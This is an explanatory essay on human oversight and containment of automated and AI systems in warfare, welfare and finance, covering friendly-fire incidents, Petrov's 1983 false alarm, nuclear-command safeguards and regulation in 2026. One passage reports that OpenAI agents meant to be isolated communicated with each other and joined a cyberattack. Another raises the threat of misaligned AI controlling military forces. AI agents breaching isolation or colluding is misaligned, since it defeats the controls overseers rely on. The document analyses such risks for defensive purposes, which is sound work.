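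Another American warship made a similar mistake in December 2024, when the USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American jets over the Red Sea and hit one. Air Force Times (2025) reports that a data link had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. The Navy's investigation found that people wrongly believed the link and the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft were working properly. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, the first clear warning from outside the ship came from a legal officer elsewhere in the group, who saw friendly markings on a contact that others were treating as an incoming missile. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, too quickly for the warning to save the first jet.

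### The false alarm of 1983

The best-known example of a person catching a machine's error occurred on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

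Petrov later gave several reasons. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. The system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radar, which could detect missiles only once they rose above the horizon, showed nothing. Even so, he put the odds at about fifty-fifty when he made his report.

Petrov's one correct guess cannot prove that human judgement is reliable in a nuclear crisis, although it is sometimes cited as proof. If the attack had been real, the same distrust of the warning would have been a disastrous case of algorithm aversion. Petrov did not control any missiles. His superiors would have had to believe the warning and order a launch, so nobody knows how close the world came to war.

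Petrov was able to doubt the machine partly because it had a short record rather than ten years of correct reports, and partly because he could see that radar and satellites disagreed. A modern system might combine both sources into a single estimate, such as a 60% chance of attack. That estimate could be more accurate on average than either source alone, but the duty officer would not see the disagreement that made Petrov suspicious.

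### Time, independent information and authority to refuse

The people who caught errors in these cases used information that did not come from the output they were checking. The officials in the Chinese ship case went back to the original intelligence, Petrov had radar, and the legal officer in the Red Sea had a different screen. An organisation that wants its overseers to catch mistakes should therefore decide what independent evidence they will see before it decides how many signatures to require.

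Overseers need time mainly to obtain that evidence. If comparing a target with a recent satellite image takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours each for a team of 20. That is impossible during a missile attack, but easy when a military selects its targets days before it starts a war. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, made a similar distinction about Minab, telling Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an emergency.

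Evidence and time are of little use to an overseer who lacks the authority to refuse. The officer on the Vincennes could voice a doubt but could not stop the missiles. Formal authority can also disappear in practice if a commander rewards officers for the number of targets they approve or asks for a written explanation only when they refuse one. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that human judgement becomes increasingly procedural when armed forces associate success with the speed and scale of targeting. One remedy is to make refusal the default, so that a strike or the suspension of a payment goes ahead only after the overseer has recorded the independent evidence for it.

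An organisation can also measure whether its overseers catch errors. Airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real luggage and recording whether the screener notices. A benefit office could likewise plant known errors among the recommendations its officers review, and cancel them before they affected anyone. If the officers caught 40 of 50 planted errors, the office could estimate that they miss about one in five. The planted errors would also keep mistakes from becoming so rare that officers stopped looking for them.

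Such tests cover only the mistakes that testers thought to plant. Central Command could have added a hundred wrongly labelled buildings to its target lists and measured how often its staff noticed. But if it had taken the correct labels from the same database as the lists, it would have counted the school in Minab as a military site and recorded an error for any officer who questioned that label.

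## Whether failures can be contained

Careful overseers can stop some mistakes from taking effect, but others will get through. The harm from those mistakes depends on how much one system controls and whether anything can stop it. At present, officers and soldiers may keep a bad order from spreading through an army by refusing it. Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that automation could remove this protection.

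### What an army loses when nobody can refuse

Each level of an army breaks its orders into smaller ones. A general's order to take an island becomes, several levels down, an order to steer one ship to certain coordinates. Subordinates nearly always obey, because otherwise the army could not act as a whole. But they can question an order that does not match what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal.

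Suppose an illegal order has to pass through five officers, each with a 20% chance of refusing it. If they decide independently, the order gets past all of them 33% of the time (0.8 to the power of 5). If software that always obeys replaces four of them, the order gets through 80% of the time. Real officers influence one another, so five of them probably offer less protection than the 33% figure implies.

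Machines have begun to replace military personnel at the lowest level. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, one crewed aircraft directs a few drones, which do the work of pilots who could have hesitated. Next, a lead drone might receive a general task, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and divide it among a swarm. Torges sees no reason in principle why automation would stop there. In the extreme case, one person would command a force made entirely of machines, and anyone who took over that position would control all of it. The risk rises well before that point, as fewer people or systems control a decisive share of the force.

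Torges describes three threats to such a force. First, a foreign enemy could hack it. Second, an insider could use it to stage a coup. Third, the AI systems could make a catastrophic mistake or turn out to be misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their owners did not intend.

Armies have their own reasons not to command everything from one place. Breaking Defense (2024), a military news site, reports that Russia repeatedly lost generals to precision strikes in Ukraine, and that Chinese doctrine treats large headquarters as targets. The experts it cites would rather use AI to help lower-level units act on their own initiative. That would slow the concentration of control, but scattered headquarters can still fail at the same time if they run the same software.

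### Three safeguards from nuclear command

Nuclear weapons already give a few people control of overwhelming force. The American system for controlling them has to carry out authorised launches and prevent all others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites estimates that it consists of more than 200 separate systems. Torges thinks armies could adopt three kinds of safeguard from nuclear command.

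Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Since the 1960s, many American nuclear weapons have had locks that need a code. A commander's computer could similarly sign each order with a secret key, and a drone could check the signature before acting, so that an intruder on the radio network could not forge an order. But a signature does not protect against someone who steals the key, or against a commander who gives a terrible order, because that order is genuine.

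Containment means limiting how much of the force any one person or system can reach. If one system controls 1,000 drones, an intruder who captures it gets all of them. If ten systems control 100 drones each, the intruder gets 100, and the other 900 may be able to stop those. However, if all ten systems have the same flaw, the intruder can capture the other nine in the same way, so Torges also recommends avoiding any vulnerability that all the systems share. Barriers between systems can fail too. According to the evaluation group METR, many OpenAI agents communicated with each other and joined in a cyberattack in July 2026, although they were supposed to be isolated. This is evidence that AI agents can act together unexpectedly.

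Soundness of command means checking orders from the top. A country could require more than one party to approve the use of the force, or let subordinates refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality. In American missile bunkers, two officers have to turn their keys together, but this mainly protects against a rogue crew. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that American doctrine gives the president authority over nuclear operations. In China, that authority rests solely with the chairman of the Central Military Commission, according to AI Frontiers.

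Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, because both protect their control. They often resist soundness because it restricts them, and it usually can't take effect without their agreement. They may also have reasons other than self-interest to resist. In a missile attack, requiring a second person's approval might block a justified response if nobody could reach that person.

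Commanders may also resist safeguards that slow them down. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, said that until 1977 the Air Force kept the codes meant to prevent unauthorised launch of its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros, so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

Engineers could program drones to refuse illegal orders, but 1,000 drones running the same program would tend to obey or refuse together. An enemy who learned what made them refuse could also exploit it, for example by painting hospital markings on an ammunition depot.

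### Varied suppliers and limits on each system

Welfare offices and banks need containment too, because it can limit the damage from AI failures they may not be able to predict. Regulators usually expect a firm to identify its risks, put safeguards in place, watch for failures and then make improvements. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain that this works badly for AI agents because the company that trained the model and the contractor that adapted it each know about different risks and may keep them confidential. Other risks appear only when their products interact.

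Buying from several suppliers protects an institution from a single point of failure. During the CrowdStrike outage, computers that used other security software kept running. Using several suppliers does much less to prevent correlated failure, because leading models from different companies share many of their mistakes. A ministry with three suppliers could probably keep working if one went bankrupt or had an outage, but if one supplier's model misread a residence permit, the ministry could not count on the other two models to catch the error. It would also have to pay for three contracts and three sets of tests.

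Institutions tend to share software to save money. Under Pentagon guidance that took effect in September 2026, departments are to reuse existing software by default, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Any fault in that software then spreads with it. But the guidance also requires developers to record which AI models and versions they used, which should make it easier to find every program that a faulty model affected.

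An institution can also limit how much any one system may decide. Suppose a benefit office lets software stop no more than 1,000 payments a week and sends any further cases to an officer. If a faulty update or an intruder tried to stop 60,000 payments, the other 59,000 families would still get their money that week. Robodebt, which sent 20,000 notices a week, would have reached such a limit on its first day. The limit protects against both a single point of failure and a correlated failure too large for the appeals team. But during a real surge in fraud, the office will keep paying some people who are not entitled to the money.

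In August 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that held the resulting trades, but had not connected the limit to any control that could stop the orders. A limit that automatically blocked further orders would probably have prevented most of the loss.

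Other limits depend on the kind of decision. The Pentagon guidance lets AI write software but requires a person to approve any AI-generated change that affects safety or security. The rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

### Trading halts and staged rollouts

A trading halt interrupts a cascade. The five-second pause during the Flash Crash was enough for prices to start recovering, and American exchanges have since added more halts. If the S&P 500 index falls by 7% in a day, for example, all American share trading normally stops for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. It is hard to tell how much the halts helped, because the US central bank was also intervening heavily.

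Badly designed trading halts can make a cascade worse. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Investors rushed to sell before they lost the chance, the market closed early on two of the first four days, and the regulator abandoned the scheme that week. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds almost 1,300 times, and traders then struggled to value funds whose holdings had stopped trading.

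A government could use similar halts, for example by pausing new debt notices automatically if successful appeals suddenly doubled. It would have to choose carefully what to pause, because a family may not be able to buy food if its benefit stops, whereas an exchange can close for 15 minutes without much harm. The safer design would stop the software from changing any payments and keep paying the old amounts. The government would then overpay some people, and those whose circumstances had just become worse would wait longer for an increase. In war there may be no safe state to return to, because pausing the software would not stop a missile already in flight.

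A staged rollout, which sends a new version of the software to a small group first, protects against a correlated failure caused by a faulty update. In the earlier benefits example, such an update caused 60,000 errors in a month, but the appeals team could correct only 5,000. If the service had first used the update for 2% of cases, there would have been 1,200 errors, and the team could have corrected them all.

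CrowdStrike used to send the kind of update that caused its outage to all customers at once, but has since adopted staged releases. Crashing computers reveal a fault within minutes, so even a short first stage would have prevented most of the damage. Wrong decisions can take much longer to notice. If claimants need six weeks to appeal, a one-week stage will reveal almost no errors. The first stage also has to resemble the full rollout. HMRC's pilot relied on experienced officers, so it showed little about what temporary staff would do in the full rollout.

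Staging an update makes most users wait for improvements, which is dangerous if the update repairs a security flaw that attackers already know about. Two people with identical claims may also get different answers because one of them is in the test group.

### Manual fallback and stress tests

Manual fallback means keeping staff who can do the essential work without the software. It can keep a service running after a failure, but it does not prevent any of the three routes to systemic failure. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The power companies sent workers to the substations to switch the equipment back on by hand, and restored supply within about six hours. After a cyberattack in 2019, the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro ran many of its production lines manually, and some retired workers came back to help.

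The retired workers were useful because they remembered the old methods. A company that automated its work 30 years ago may have no such workers left to call. Military Times' *The military’s fabled ‘human in the loop’ for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that people who only approve a machine's actions lose the skill to supervise it. Staff therefore need regular practice at doing the work themselves, and institutions have to pay for that practice even though it looks unnecessary in most years.

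Even then, the fallback will be much smaller than the system it replaces. If officers in the benefits service decide 5% of cases by hand to stay in practice, they can handle 5,000 of the 100,000 decisions in an ordinary month. During a failure they would have to deal with the most urgent cases first. The service could pay everyone else the same amount as last month. This would require little more than a recent copy of the payment list and a way to send the money without the AI.

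Regulators use stress tests to look for weaknesses before a real failure exposes them. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British finance, run AI-specific stress tests. In an ordinary stress test, a regulator describes an imaginary recession and works out whether each bank would survive it. In a test for AI, the regulator might examine what every bank would do if the most widely used model went offline for a week or suddenly rated a healthy industry as risky.

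Testing many firms together can reveal correlated failures and cascades that no firm would find by testing itself. In 2023 and 2024, the Bank of England asked about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms how they would respond to the same market shock. Each firm's plan looked reasonable on its own, but some funds planned to borrow more from banks than the banks were willing to lend. A similar test for AI could reveal conflicting plans, such as several banks naming the same company as their backup supplier.

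But a stress test covers only the dangers its designers imagine. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. Tests also take up staff time and require firms to reveal confidential plans. They help prevent failures only if somebody fixes the weaknesses they find, and a firm may put off the repairs if the regulator cannot force it to act.

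### The rules in December 2026

Governments have made few binding rules about containment, and most of those leave out the software that military staffs use most.

In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp call this a valuable first step. The agreement does not cover the warnings and plans that shape the decision, so a president could comply with it while relying on an AI system's false report of an attack. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) says that countries still need to turn the principle into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* recommends that every nuclear-armed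 state review its systems with AI in mind.

A stricter agreement would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors used to measure neutrons from warheads to enforce a treaty that banned one type of Soviet missile but allowed another that looked the same from outside. No comparable instrument can show whether an AI system will behave dangerously, or whether a general's assessment came from a human staff or a language model. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that countries may have to begin with confidence-building measures, such as telling one another more about how they use military AI.

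In the United States, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons, which can attack with little or no human help, to leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, points out that the directive does not cover decision-support systems such as Maven. They blame this gap on the assumption that human judgement is safe as long as a person makes the final decision. They would extend the directive to these systems, make one named person accountable for each engagement, and require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. The review requirement would be a heavy burden for an army that wants to process 1,000 targets a day.

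In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and asked for a new review every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, and the order's wording on autonomous weapons does not guarantee that the update will cover decision-support systems.

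The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules for civilian AI. It classes systems that assess people for public benefits or credit as high-risk. Their makers have to test them, manage their risks, keep records, and design them so that a person can oversee and stop them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, so a ministry can introduce a benefits system that does not meet them before then. The Act excludes purely military AI. Its high-risk duties apply to each system separately and do not limit how many banks or ministries may depend on the same one.

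On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to begin drafting international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a slower path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

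The drafters will also have to agree on what human control means. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025. NATO instead refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which gives commanders more freedom. Under either wording, software that only recommends targets may again fall outside the rules, because an officer still approves the attack.

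The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) notes that countries face no penalty for ignoring the existing voluntary principles on military AI. It also warns that AI systems become harder to remove as armed forces build their routines around them. An agreement in 2028 may therefore come too late to affect the systems that armed forces are buying now.

### Whether rivals would accept slower systems

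A country may reject safeguards that slow it down if it expects its rivals to do without them. Torges accepts that once an enemy automates its forces, a country may feel compelled to do the same. In a memo on defences against drones, signed in September 2026, the Pentagon told commanders to weigh the risk of waiting alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials who reject a request must sign an explanation. These rules make sense against a drone that arrives in seconds, but they also make it harder to refuse a request than to approve one.

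A government might deliberately give up human control. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If a machine will retaliate whatever the government later decides, an enemy cannot hope that the government will back down. But the government also could not stop the machine from retaliating after a false alarm.

Commanders want reliable control as much as they want speed, because a drone fleet that an enemy can hack, or that attacks its own side, is a weakness. The Associated Press reports that Trump's June memorandum tells the armed forces to adopt AI faster and to make sure that it follows the chain of command. Checking the signature on an order takes a fraction of a second. Dividing a force among separate control systems costs money and makes coordination somewhat harder, but it need not slow down each unit.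 An army could therefore adopt both measures without falling behind its rivals.

Checking that an order is sound takes time, but an army needs to do it mainly when leaders commit the force, not each time a drone fires. If staff have planned an operation for three weeks, waiting ten more minutes for a second person's approval makes little difference. During a missile attack, leaders may have only ten minutes to respond, so a country without missile submarines to retaliate with later has more reason to refuse this safeguard.

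Among military systems, failures are hardest to contain in a weapon that has lost contact with its commanders. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that Congress should require a minimum of human involvement in decisions to kill, and that this would make armed forces more effective. It also acknowledges that autonomy is especially useful when an enemy is jamming communications, which is when nobody can step in to correct a mistake. Commanders would have to set limits in advance, such as the area a drone may enter, how long it may search and how many targets it may attack. The drone would miss some opportunities to attack, but a mistake could not spread beyond those limits.

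None of this helps if the leader is the danger. A leader planning a coup wants genuine orders, secure systems and complete obedience, so better control over the force would make the coup easier. Only soundness of command protects against this threat, and a leader who already has an automated army has little reason to accept it. A parliament would have more influence before it paid for the army, when it could require a second approval as a condition of funding.
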